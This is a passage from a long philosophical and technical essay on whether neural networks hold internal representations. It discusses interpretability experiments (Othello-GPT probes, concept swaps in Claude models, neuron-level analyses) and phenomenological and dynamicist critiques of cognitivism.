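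A negative result is harder to interpret because two parts of a network may each be enough to produce an answer. Removing one then leaves the answer unchanged, even though that part was helping to produce it. One state may also carry information about several features, so Harding suggests testing after an intervention whether probes for the other features still give the same predictions.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

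Othello-GPT is a good example of using probing and intervention together. The original team found that a non-linear probe could read the position of the discs from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly. They also showed that changing the encoded position could change the model's moves in some situations.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes failed. They were trained to tell black discs from white ones, but the network encodes whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of a disc is c = m × t, where 1 means black. No weighted sum of m and t gives the right colour in all four cases, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour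 from them, but a non-linear one can.

Linear probes succeeded once researchers trained them to label each tile "mine", "yours" or "empty". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that their accuracy rises from 90.8% in the first of the model's eight layers to 99.5% in the sixth. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, since one can usually tell whether a tile is empty by checking whether anyone has played there. Knowing who owns a disc is harder, because a single move can flip many discs.

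Researchers added a vector to the model's activations to flip one tile from "yours" to "mine", while leaving the list of moves unchanged. The model's predictions then fitted the altered board. Those moves do not produce that board, so the predictions were based on a false position, which is what we would expect if the activations represent the board.

Yetman adds that, late in a game, the model in this work often computes its next move before it has computed the board. By then nearly every empty tile is a legal move, so the model can choose one without using the rest of the position. A network can therefore use a representation at one point in a game without relying on it throughout.

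Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the finding beyond one small model by training seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal states to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar board features. This supports the information condition more than the conditions about use. Othello's board is also unusually simple to describe, with sixty-four tiles and three possible states for each.

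### Swapping the middle step of an argument

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues applied the same approach to ordinary language. They replaced the representation of Texas with that of California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model answered "Sacramento". In July 2026, some of the same researchers published a larger set of such experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues), which mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

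Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for states that dispose a model to say a certain word, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final layer would change if one slightly changed each number in an earlier layer ℓ. The team averaged these tables over many positions in a thousand texts, which gave one matrix J_ℓ for each layer. They then scored every word in the vocabulary for an activation h_ℓ with

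scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

where norm rescales the numbers and W_U is the model's own final step for turning activations into words. The averaging matters because it separates a general readiness to say "spider" from whatever the activation happens to do in one particular text. It also gives each word its own direction in activation space.

The researchers swapped two concepts by exchanging how far the activation extended in each concept's direction. For example, if the "spider" and "ant" directions were at right angles, an activation that extended 5 units towards "spider" and 1 towards "ant" would now extend 1 towards "spider" and 5 towards "ant". They left the rest of the activation unchanged.

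The researchers gave the model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the lens in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On fifty similar two-step questions, the swap produced the predicted new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

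The model seems to have used the animal before it had the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, and found that swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier. If the animal swap had worked only because the direction for "spider" already contains a little of "8", both swaps should have worked in the same layers.

Longer chains show the same order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the lens first. The next result, 42, followed about eight percent of the model's depth later, and 49 appeared there only in the final layers. The method also works on plans. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with the words "coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned rhyme with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

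### A shared workspace

A state that helps a model answer one question might still be only a step in one fixed sequence of computations. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether different processes in the model could use the same state. The idea came from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain's many specialised processes work mostly separately, and that we become conscious of information when it enters a shared "workspace" where all of them can use it. They took no position on whether a model has experiences.

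In one test, researchers replaced the direction for France with the one for China and asked about France's capital, language and continent. The model answered all three questions as if they were about China. Of 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 gave the predicted answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst, and failures were concentrated in cases where the lens had barely detected the original concept. The results are good evidence of shared representations for some concepts but poor evidence for others, such as small numbers, which the model may store in some other form.

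Another experiment shows in a real model why probing isn't enough. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations while it read the question. When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so someone who had only read the activations would have had no reason to expect different results.

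The lens can also miss a representation. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model must have represented the length in both cases, but the lens detects only the form that the model can report.

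This form of representation makes up a small part of the network's activity. The researchers built probes for the unspoken middle step in ninety questions, and divided each probe's direction into a part that the lens could detect and a remainder. The detectable part made up 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and 6% when the researchers held the detectable part fixed. So most of what a probe finds may have little effect on the answer.

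The researchers chose the lens's directions by their effect on the model's words, so we should expect changing those directions to change what the model reports. It is less obvious that the same directions should carry the middle step of an inference or affect the choice of an author. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it misses anything the model cannot readily put into words.

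The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities between the model and the workspace they study in humans. Their commentary developed from repeated exchanges with one of the paper's lead authors while the work was still changing. The model also lacks some features the theory describes in brains, including recurrent connections, which feed later activity back into earlier stages. The case for representations rests on the swaps and doesn't depend on the comparison with the brain or on any claim about consciousness.

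### Can a single neuron represent something?

All these directions span many nodes. For years, most researchers thought this was unavoidable, because individual neurons, the nodes inside MLP layers, seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores the features as overlapping patterns.

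Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. They used one to find the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had made sense, but 99–100% did after Cammarata trained the model with later improvements in architecture, keeping the size and data the same.

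Results in language models are similar. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimated that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. Neurons that seem to have several functions have often developed them from one. For example, a neuron that began by detecting the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

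Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job and how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines, which could be called one job or two. Among the critics *Media Monitor* cites, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

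In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, ran some of the missing tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a newer Qwen model raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The team also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage or a random piece of text would activate the neuron. When the team removed the neuron, this second model could also simulate its strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage. The researchers concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

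These tests answer Potts's complaint better than Hilton's. One can know what each part of an engine does without knowing how the engine works, and larger models use more parts at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high because the largest model has many more neurons.

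Most earlier work examined what makes a neuron active. Anthropic's study of 23 November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined what a neuron contributes to the output when it is active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the fourth Gospel, traditionally attributed to John. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John", although the topics look unrelated.

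In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The neuron for "John" seems to stand for a word that the model may be about to produce rather than for a person, since the two Johns are unrelated.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. If this holds generally, researchers can study the network itself instead of a second network trained to imitate it. Whether representations exist does not depend on the outcome, because a direction across a thousand neurons can meet Yetman's conditions as well as a single neuron can. The dispute is about where to look for representations and how many parts an explanation will need.

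### Several circuits in one network

An explanation can name real parts of a network, predict its behaviour perfectly and still not be the only one that does. Suppose a network receives two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and has to tell whether they differ. It has four hidden nodes:

h₁ = max(0, a − b),  h₂ = max(0, b − a),  h₃ = max(0, a + b),  h₄ = max(0, a + b − 1)

y = ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄

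It outputs "different" whenever y is above 0.25. We can compare the whole network with a version that keeps only two of the nodes.

| a, b | y from h₁ and h₂ alone | y from h₃ and h₄ alone | y from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of nodes gives the right answer every time. Nodes h₁ and h₂ detect whether one input is on without the other, while h₃ and h₄ detect whether at least one is on and then subtract the case in which both are. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour could find either pair and stop. Two researchers could therefore publish incompatible accounts of the algorithm that both match the network's behaviour perfectly.

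Large networks show signs of the same redundancy. Factual recall in language models can run through several distinct sets of layers, and work on linear representations in Othello-GPT found hints of more than one circuit for legal moves late in the game. Shone and Dunlap report that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. They also found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a computation can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

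Non-uniqueness means that a circuit may suffice for a behaviour without being the one that produces it. It also weakens arguments from removal, since we can delete either pair of nodes in the example without changing any answer. But the nodes can still affect the output. If we set h₁ to 1 while both inputs are 0, y becomes 0.5 and the network wrongly answers "different". The Othello and spider experiments both insert false states in this way, which can reveal a causal role that deletion would hide.

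Deciding what a network represents is harder when two descriptions fit the same states. We could describe Othello-GPT as tracking whether each disc is "mine" or "yours", or as tracking the disc's colour and whose turn it is, because c = m × t translates one description into the other. The linear probes and the simple form of the intervention favour "mine" and "yours", but they do not rule out every other description. A further experiment can help only where two descriptions predict different results.

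How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Detecting one dangerous plan in a model does not require the only correct account of everything else in it. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has moved, mainly for practical reasons, towards work that can help with safety now or within about eighteen months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down.

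### Features in untrained networks

Features that look meaningful may not reflect anything the network has learned. Researchers have found such features by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The summary scores commonly used to judge sparse autoencoders often could not show whether the features came from anything the network had learned.

Part of the explanation may be that text already has plenty of structure before it enters a network. For example, two sentences about bridges share many words. Random weights scramble the numbers that represent the text, but they tend to leave similar inputs close together, so a direction that is active mainly for sentences about bridges can remain. Random networks may also add or amplify such structure.

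This is a serious problem for anyone who lists features with striking examples and concludes that the network has learned these concepts. It also affects probing, because an untrained network can carry plenty of information about its input. Researchers should therefore run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and count only the results that exceed the untrained copy's. Some features of trained models clearly pass this comparison.

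The doubt applies much less to evidence from interventions. An untrained network can meet Yetman's information condition, but it has no robust behaviour for that information to support. Researchers might find a direction in it that responds to spiders and another that responds to ants. Swapping them could not change the network's answer from 8 legs, correct for a spider, to 6, correct for an ant, because the network never learned how many legs either animal has.

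## The phenomenological argument against symbolic explanation

Researchers who swap "spider" for "ant" inside a language model study it from the outside, whereas phenomenologists start from a person's own experience of perceiving, acting and thinking. Phenomenologists have long held that this experience contains far fewer symbols than cognitivists suppose. In 2023, Beckmann and colleagues used phenomenologists' descriptions of experience to argue for a different account of neural networks.

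### Bracketing, habit and skill

When we look at a cup on a desk, we take for granted that the cup is there and will still be there when we leave the room. Edmund Husserl called this everyday belief the natural attitude. He proposed that philosophers suspend it, without denying it, and describe how the cup appears. He called this suspension the epoché, or bracketing. We can then notice that seeing is always seeing something, a feature of experience that phenomenologists call intentionality. We see the cup itself, rather than finding a picture of a cup in our minds and inferring that a real one is causing it, so the description doesn't include a separate inner representation.

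Maurice Merleau-Ponty applied this method to the body and its habits. His best-known example is a blind man with a cane. Merleau-Ponty argued that a man who is used to his cane feels the object at the tip, and that the cane has become something he perceives with. He rejected the view, which he called "intellectualist", that the man infers the position of the cane from the pressure on his hand, and then the shape of the object from the position of the cane. Çavuş and Yoshimi, in *A Pluralist Approach to Merleau-Pontian Cognitive Science*, quote a similar example about typing. Many people type fluently but cannot say where the letters are on the keyboard, and Merleau-Ponty called this "knowledge in the hands".

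The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used these ideas to argue against symbolic AI. According to *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), he targeted the assumption that human intelligence works by following formal rules on discrete symbols. Dreyfus held that drivers and chess players improve because situations come to look different to them, not because they store more representations. On this view, someone who knows a city well doesn't need an inner map, because their learning is in how the streets now look to them. As Dreyfus put it, "the best model of the world is the world itself". He welcomed neural networks because they showed how past experience could shape present action without specific memories being stored.

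Some critics in this tradition are less enthusiastic than he is. *The Metaphysics We Train* agrees that deep learning avoids the problem of rule-following but argues that it has another, "optimization as ontology", roughly the habit of treating whatever exists as something to optimise. Phenomenology alone is therefore not a reason to prefer networks to symbols.

### Neuro-representationalism

Beckmann and colleagues argue mainly against a modern form of cognitivism that they call neuro-representationalism. Its supporters believe that the world consists of the entities natural science describes, that the brain learns symbols for these entities, and that what we consciously experience is the brain's model of the world. In this view, for instance, when light of a certain wavelength reaches the eye, the colour we see is only a mental representation of it.

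Beckmann and colleagues find this picture throughout machine learning. An influential 2015 article on deep learning introduced networks as machines that discover representations in raw data. A 2022 textbook explained hidden layers by saying that our brain thinks in edges and contours. In deep reinforcement learning, a network learns to choose actions that earn rewards. Teachers often introduce this network as a brain facing an external environment, and researchers say it builds an internal "world model".

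The cognitivist reading is still current. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats embeddings, the lists of activations a network computes for a word or an image, as a form of knowledge representation, and attention layers as a formal version of selective focus. It also describes opaque internal representations as a weakness that deep learning inherited from cognitivism. Beckmann and colleagues do not consider opacity a weakness, because lived experience should lead us to expect it.

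A researcher can easily hold one of the beliefs that make up neuro-representationalism without holding the others. For example, they can say that Othello-GPT represents the board and have no opinion on whether people see the world or a model of it.

### Computational phenomenology

Beckmann and colleagues call their alternative "computational phenomenology". They describe a mental process as it appears in experience, then compare it with the mechanism that a trained network uses for a similar task. Ramstead and colleagues had already used the name in *From Generative Models to Generative Passages* for a different project, which builds formal models of the inferences that best explain an experience.

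We can set out their argument against symbols in five steps:

1. Cognitivists explain thinking by symbols that stand for entities in a ready-made world, one that exists independently of any mind.
2. A network's operations do not decompose into operations on such symbols.
3. Engineers call a network's embeddings representations, but embeddings represent something only for the engineers who use them.
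4. Our own skills are similarly opaque to us, and we exercise them without being aware of any symbols.
5. Therefore, we describe networks better as forming habits than as manipulating symbols.

Premise 1 draws on a comparison with the Turing machine, the simple abstract computer on which cognitivists modelled the mind. Whoever builds such a machine decides what each mark on its tape means. Nobody did this for the marks in our heads, and we cannot step outside our own representations to compare them with the world. Beckmann and colleagues reject one reply a cognitivist could make, that networks solve the problem because they seem to learn their symbols without anyone assigning them. They argue that this assumes networks contain symbols. They also argue that running a network on an ordinary computer doesn't supply symbols, because nobody chose what the resulting ones and zeros stand for.

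Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) make premise 2 more precise in the final version of their paper, published in June under the milder title *An Alternative to Cognitivism*. They say that networks are not "elementwise representational", which would require every variable, relation and parameter in a network to represent something in what it models. Even quite simple networks seem to fail this demanding test, but a network could fail it while containing thousands of representations.

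In support of premise 3, they observe that engineers often reuse the activations from a late layer of one network for a new task. This shows that the activations contain something useful. But each set of activations, called an embedding, corresponds to a single image rather than a general property, and nobody can perfectly reconstruct the image from it.

The conclusion comes with its own vocabulary, much of it from Merleau-Ponty.

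| Term | In lived experience | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Sedimentation | Past experiences settle together, like particles in a liquid, and are not stored one by one | Training adjusts the weights |
| Habit | A skill that shapes what we perceive and do | The trained weights |
| Optimal grip | A balance with our surroundings that lets us act confidently | A balance between the weights, the task and the data |
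| Re-activation | We imagine something by reusing the habits with which we perceive it | Part of a trained network becomes active again |

Beckmann and colleagues reject only unconscious symbols. They accept that language and reasoning depend on distinct units that we use consciously. For example, a concept lets us both recognise things and draw conclusions. Someone who doesn't know what a platypus looks like may still know that it is a mammal. Beckmann and colleagues compare recognition with image classifiers, and drawing conclusions with language models that fill in missing words. The published version adds the important caveat that people learn and use language together, and networks have nothing equivalent to this shared world.

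### RotNet and the tilted room

One of their comparisons concerns how people know which way is up. Merleau-Ponty discussed an experiment by the psychologist Max Wertheimer in which someone sees a room through a mirror that makes it look tilted by 45 degrees. After a few minutes, the room suddenly looks upright. Merleau-Ponty thought this happens once the viewer begins to inhabit the reflected room, ready to open its cupboard or sit at its table. The viewer can tell from objects, especially faces, that something is tilted, and these objects also anchor the shift.

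RotNet, a 2018 network, learned to tell whether a picture was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Its attention maps, which show where in an image its activations are strongest, highlight faces. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that RotNet and human viewers judge rotation in a similar way.

Most photographs show faces the right way up, however, so faces are a good clue for any system that has to detect an image's rotation. That both RotNet and people use this clue is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Their tasks also differ, since RotNet chooses one of four labels in a single pass, whereas the viewer's whole visual field reorganises itself in preparation for action. Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge that a network's pass lacks the temporal character of perception. Bowers and colleagues complain more generally of "many unjustified claims" about similarities between deep networks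 and people, both in vision and in other domains.

Upside-down faces can look monstrous to us, and a network trained only on upright faces fails to recognise them. Beckmann and colleagues argue that a system using symbols could have undone the rotation at once, but it would need a rule for rotating images. A symbolic program that looks for two eyes above a mouth would also fail on an inverted face.

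The comparison is more useful as a source of experiments. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that phenomenologists could test whether people rely on faces as RotNet does. For instance, an experimenter could hang portraits in the mirrored room, some at the same angle as the furniture and some at a different angle, and measure how long the room takes to look upright.

### DeepDream and the imagined Pantheon

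The philosopher David Hume thought of mental images as faint copies of past perceptions. Jean-Paul Sartre objected that an image is an act of imagining something, not a thing that we keep in consciousness and look at. He pointed out that we can imagine the Pantheon without being able to count its columns, and that an imagined friend can appear from the front and in profile at once. An ordinary picture would have a definite number of columns and a single viewpoint.

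Beckmann and colleagues propose that we imagine by re-activating the habits with which we perceive. On this view, when we imagine something red, we "imagine redly": we reuse the process that lets us see red things, rather than looking up a stored symbol for red.

Their model for this is DeepDream, a technique that produces images from a network trained to classify them. Training changes the weights, but DeepDream leaves them fixed and changes the input. It can start from random noise and repeatedly apply

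x ← x + η ∂s/∂x

where x is the list of pixel values, s is the activation of the output node for a label such as "banana", and η sets the size of each step. We can try this on the one-node network from the beginning, whose trained weights were about 1.10 and 1.35. Its output rises by about 1.49 for each unit of input. If we start at x = 1 with η = 0.1, one step raises the input to 1.15 and the output from 1.49 to 1.71. In an image classifier, many such steps turn noise into shapes that the network strongly associates with the label. Beckmann and colleagues find Sartre's two peculiarities in the results, since the number of parts is often unclear and several viewpoints overlap.

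This argument works well against Hume's stored copies but is much weaker against symbols. A symbolic program could store the expression HAS-COLUMNS(PANTHEON) without storing the number of columns. It could then report that the Pantheon has columns but not how many, like the person Sartre described, who is certain that there are columns but cannot count them. Fodor's language of thought contains sentence-like representations, and sentences can leave out details that a picture has to include.

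Few people seem to have replied to computational phenomenology in print. *Beyond the reducing valve* (Suzuki, 2026) discusses it sympathetically and describes a "Hallucination Machine" that applies DeepDream to panoramic video and shows the result in a virtual-reality headset. People who tried it reported experiences somewhat similar to psychedelic ones. Their reports are better evidence than a resemblance the researchers notice, because the participants were comparing experiences they had themselves.

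Suzuki proposes that different kinds of hallucination correspond to different settings of three components: a classifier that extracts features, a generator that produces images, and a discriminator that distinguishes images that come from the outside world from those generated internally. Loosening the constraints on the classifier should produce the geometric patterns of psychedelics. The generator's expectations should determine how realistic a hallucination is, which matters for people with Parkinson's disease who see lifelike people and animals. Experiments can test these predictions. Suzuki also refers to internal representations and draws on similarities between networks and the biological visual system, so the comparison with DeepDream can be useful without rejecting representations or setting the brain aside.

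### Symbols, representations and a ready-made world

The redness direction in the tomato-picking network is a representation but not a symbol. It is a counterexample to the cognitivist view that Beckmann and colleagues describe, which defines a representation as a symbol that stands for an entity in the world. If that definition were right, any evidence against symbols in networks would also be evidence against representations.

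Representations don't require a ready-made world in any strong sense either. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", categories that depend on whose turn it is. Pichat (2024) argues in *Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that networks construct their own categories as they learn to act on their data, rather than decoding properties already present in the world, but still describes the dimensions of each layer as concepts. We can therefore reject the realism that troubles phenomenologists and keep representations.

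That leaves the question of how an internal state can mean anything if nobody assigned it a meaning. One answer, which Beckmann later discussed with approval, is that training selects internal states for their effects, much as evolution selected hearts for pumping blood. A state can thereby acquire the function of representing something, and its activation for anything else is an error. On this account, no programmer has to assign meanings, and nobody has to step outside their own mind to compare its contents with the world.

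Beckmann and colleagues are right that an embedding's usefulness to engineers does not show that the network uses it as a representation. Their other two points are weaker. Although an embedding belongs to one image, many images can share a direction in the same layer, just as many tomatoes share the color red. A representation also need not preserve everything about its object. A street map represents Toronto, for example, but leaves out most of what someone would need to rebuild the city.

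Intervention experiments are better evidence that the network itself uses a state. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* recounts that amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature led Claude 3 Sonnet to answer a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. The feature had this effect regardless of what the engineers called it.

### What Beckmann argued later

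In 2023, Beckmann and colleagues wrote that decomposing a network into operations on symbols seemed "nowhere near". Some of the evidence that now bears on this empirical claim comes from Beckmann's later work. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and the philosopher Matthieu Queloz argue that language models develop internal structures comparable to parts of human understanding.

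They distinguish between understanding concepts, states of the world and principles. A model has something like a concept when one feature unites many appearances of the same thing. One feature for eyes, for example, responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages and to the colon in ":)". Models understand states of the world by linking features into facts, and Othello-GPT updates its facts after every move. A model grasps a principle when a single circuit replaces many memorised cases.

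The simplest circuit they describe is the induction head, which completes repeated sequences. Suppose "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" appears again later. One attention head has already marked "Jordan" as the token that follows "Michael". At the second "Michael", another head attends to the token with that mark and makes "Jordan" a likely continuation. The procedure works equally well on random tokens. In this respect it resembles the rules that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, which apply to any content of the right form.

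A more elaborate circuit appeared in a small transformer that researchers had trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 55 + 71 = 126, the answer is 13. The network treats each number as a rotation around a circle and adds the rotations, using formulas such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. It then scores each possible answer c roughly by

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

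where k is the number of times faster the rotation goes on each circle. The network uses five values of k, but two are enough to show why it needs more than one. Here are the scores that k = 1 and k = 20 would give to three candidate answers for 55 + 71.

| Candidate answer | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 20 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
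| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The slow circle barely separates 13 from 14, and the fast one barely separates 13 from 30, but combining them clearly distinguishes the right answer.

We can describe the role of every step in this circuit, so the computation is decomposable. But we would struggle to find a symbol in it, since the numbers are positions on circles and the circuit computes the answer by adding waves. The example is therefore consistent with the narrow claim that networks do not decompose into operations on symbols. But the comparison with opaque habits depends on the broader claim that a network's operations do not decompose into describable steps at all, which the example contradicts.

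Beckmann and Queloz think a whole language model is less orderly, a "motley mix" of mechanisms running in parallel. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates a total of about 92 while another finds that the last digit is 5. Some mechanisms also interfere with each other. Researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of a syllogism, but mechanisms that respond to the syllogism's content can override this circuit. As a result, models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are that apples are "vegetations" and vegetations are institutions. Finding a few clear circuits does not show that the rest of a model can be understood in the same way.

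Beckmann's two papers are compatible on symbols, because features are mostly directions and come in degrees, but they are hard to reconcile on representations. In 2023, Beckmann and colleagues accepted that some regions of a network play particular roles but rejected the idea that the network operates on representations of its own. In 2025, Beckmann and Queloz held that Othello-GPT relies on its internal representation of the board when it predicts a move.

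Part of the earlier view remains. Beckmann and Queloz write that a model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if doing so improves its predictions. This is close to optimal grip, in which a system keeps the distinctions that serve its task rather than copying the world faithfully. Beckmann and Queloz also argue, in *Re-Engineering the Concept of Understanding for AI*, that the concept of understanding needs revision before we apply it to AI.

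### Can introspection rule out inner structure?

We can walk through a doorway without consciously comparing its width with our own, but something in us may still represent the width. A shopper who sees only the total on a cash register cannot tell how the machine added the prices, and would be wrong to conclude that it took no steps. Phenomenologists are especially poorly placed to rule out hidden steps, because they deliberately set aside the brain, where they might have looked for them.

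Habits and networks are also opaque in different ways. We cannot observe from within how our habits work, whereas researchers can observe every weight and activation in a network but have trouble interpreting them. Better tools can make networks less opaque, as the addition circuit shows, without making our own habits any more visible to us.

Çavuş and Yoshimi accept much of what Merleau-Ponty wrote about skill, but distinguish two kinds of representation. Explicit representations have the structure of a sentence and involve focused attention, as when someone thinks "there is a fly on my arm". "Orienting and binding" representations combine information from the senses and use it to guide behaviour, often without attention. For example, when we reach for a glass, we have to fit our movements to its position and shape and to our own posture. Çavuş and Yoshimi argue that skilled action needs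 orienting and binding representations but does not need explicit ones.

Çavuş and Yoshimi's simplest example is a pair of Braitenberg vehicles, minimal robots with two sensors and a single motor each. The robots can circle each other indefinitely with no plan or internal control system. As they circle, the pattern of activity in each robot's sensors corresponds to the other's location, and Çavuş and Yoshimi count this pattern as a representation. A sceptic could reply that the robots merely react to each other, which makes the example less convincing than the human case. But it shows that someone can reject stored symbols and explicit plans without giving up representations.

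Merleau-Ponty's most famous case is Schneider, a veteran with a brain injury from the First World War who could blow his nose or scratch a mosquito bite but could not draw a circle in the air. Merleau-Ponty took this as support for a bodily form of knowledge that does not depend on explicit representations. Çavuş and Yoshimi agree that Schneider's bodily skills were intact, and suggest that the injury had damaged some of his explicit representations. On either reading, skilled action can survive the loss of some explicit thought, but the case does not show that skilled action involves no representation at all.

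### Habit, grip and physical explanation

The vocabulary of habit must also explain something that the older vocabulary does not. Saying that the one-node network "sedimented" its training into weights of 1.10 and 1.35 only renames what gradient descent did. The metaphor can mislead where it does add something. Merleau-Ponty's sediment consists of experiences that have settled together, and Beckmann and colleagues stress that a network draws on all its weights for every input. Yet language models can recite parts of their training data word for word. Beckmann and Queloz report that when researchers removed the components that matter for only a few inputs, models became worse at reciting and at answering factual questions from memory, while their logical reasoning largely survived. Some past experiences evidently leave a more separate trace than the image of sediment suggests.

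Beckmann and colleagues accept that the attention maps and DeepDream images that support the comparisons are themselves interpretability tools. They compare attention maps to a phenomenologist's careful attention to experience, and the deliberate removal of parts of a network to Merleau-Ponty's study of brain injuries. They also accept that particular neurons can respond to particular concepts, as long as those neurons may have other roles too. But if a region responds to red things and produces red again in imagination, it carries information about redness that the system uses. By Yetman's standard, the region may well be a representation, even if it is called a re-activated habit.

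Beckmann and colleagues set aside the material basis of cognition from the start, so their theory is not physical, though words such as "grip", "sediment" and "equilibrium" can make it sound so. Their "equilibrium" is a comparison with how we settle into our surroundings, and they give no equation for it. They also oppose the kind of mathematics that physicists since Galileo have applied to nature, which they say takes external objects for granted. Husserl called Galileo "at once a discovering and a concealing genius", because his mathematics hid the lived experience from which it came. Explaining a network by its loss and learning rate follows Galileo's tradition, so this argument does not support it.

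Beckmann and colleagues leave two options. One is to keep bracketing the material world and treat networks as models of how things come to appear to us. The other is to return to a scientific view, in which the processes of experience are physical events, and compare the networks' mechanisms with those of the brain. The second option would require evidence from neuroscience as well as from descriptions of experience.

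They present their theory as the outline of a research programme and do not claim that it is the only valid approach. A researcher who treats learning as part of lived experience, as with driving or playing chess, might use the language of habit. One who studies how the brain responds to a wavelength of light could use neuro-representationalism. The work would be hard to divide between the two approaches. Chess, for example, is an activity that the language of habit might describe, but Chalmers uses a chess program to illustrate what it would mean to log a machine's beliefs and goals.

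## Dynamical explanation in cognitive science

Beckmann and colleagues gave no equation for the "equilibrium" between a network and its task, but other opponents of cognitivism do write equations. In the 1990s, a group of psychologists and philosophers known as dynamicists proposed to explain thinking the way physicists explain a pendulum, with a rule for how its state changes from one moment to the next. Their best-known argument is about a steam engine and comes from Tim van Gelder's 1995 article *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*

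### The Watt governor

Factories needed their steam engines to run at a steady speed, even though the steam pressure varied with the fire and the load varied with the number of machines in use. James Watt solved this problem with a device already used in windmills. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

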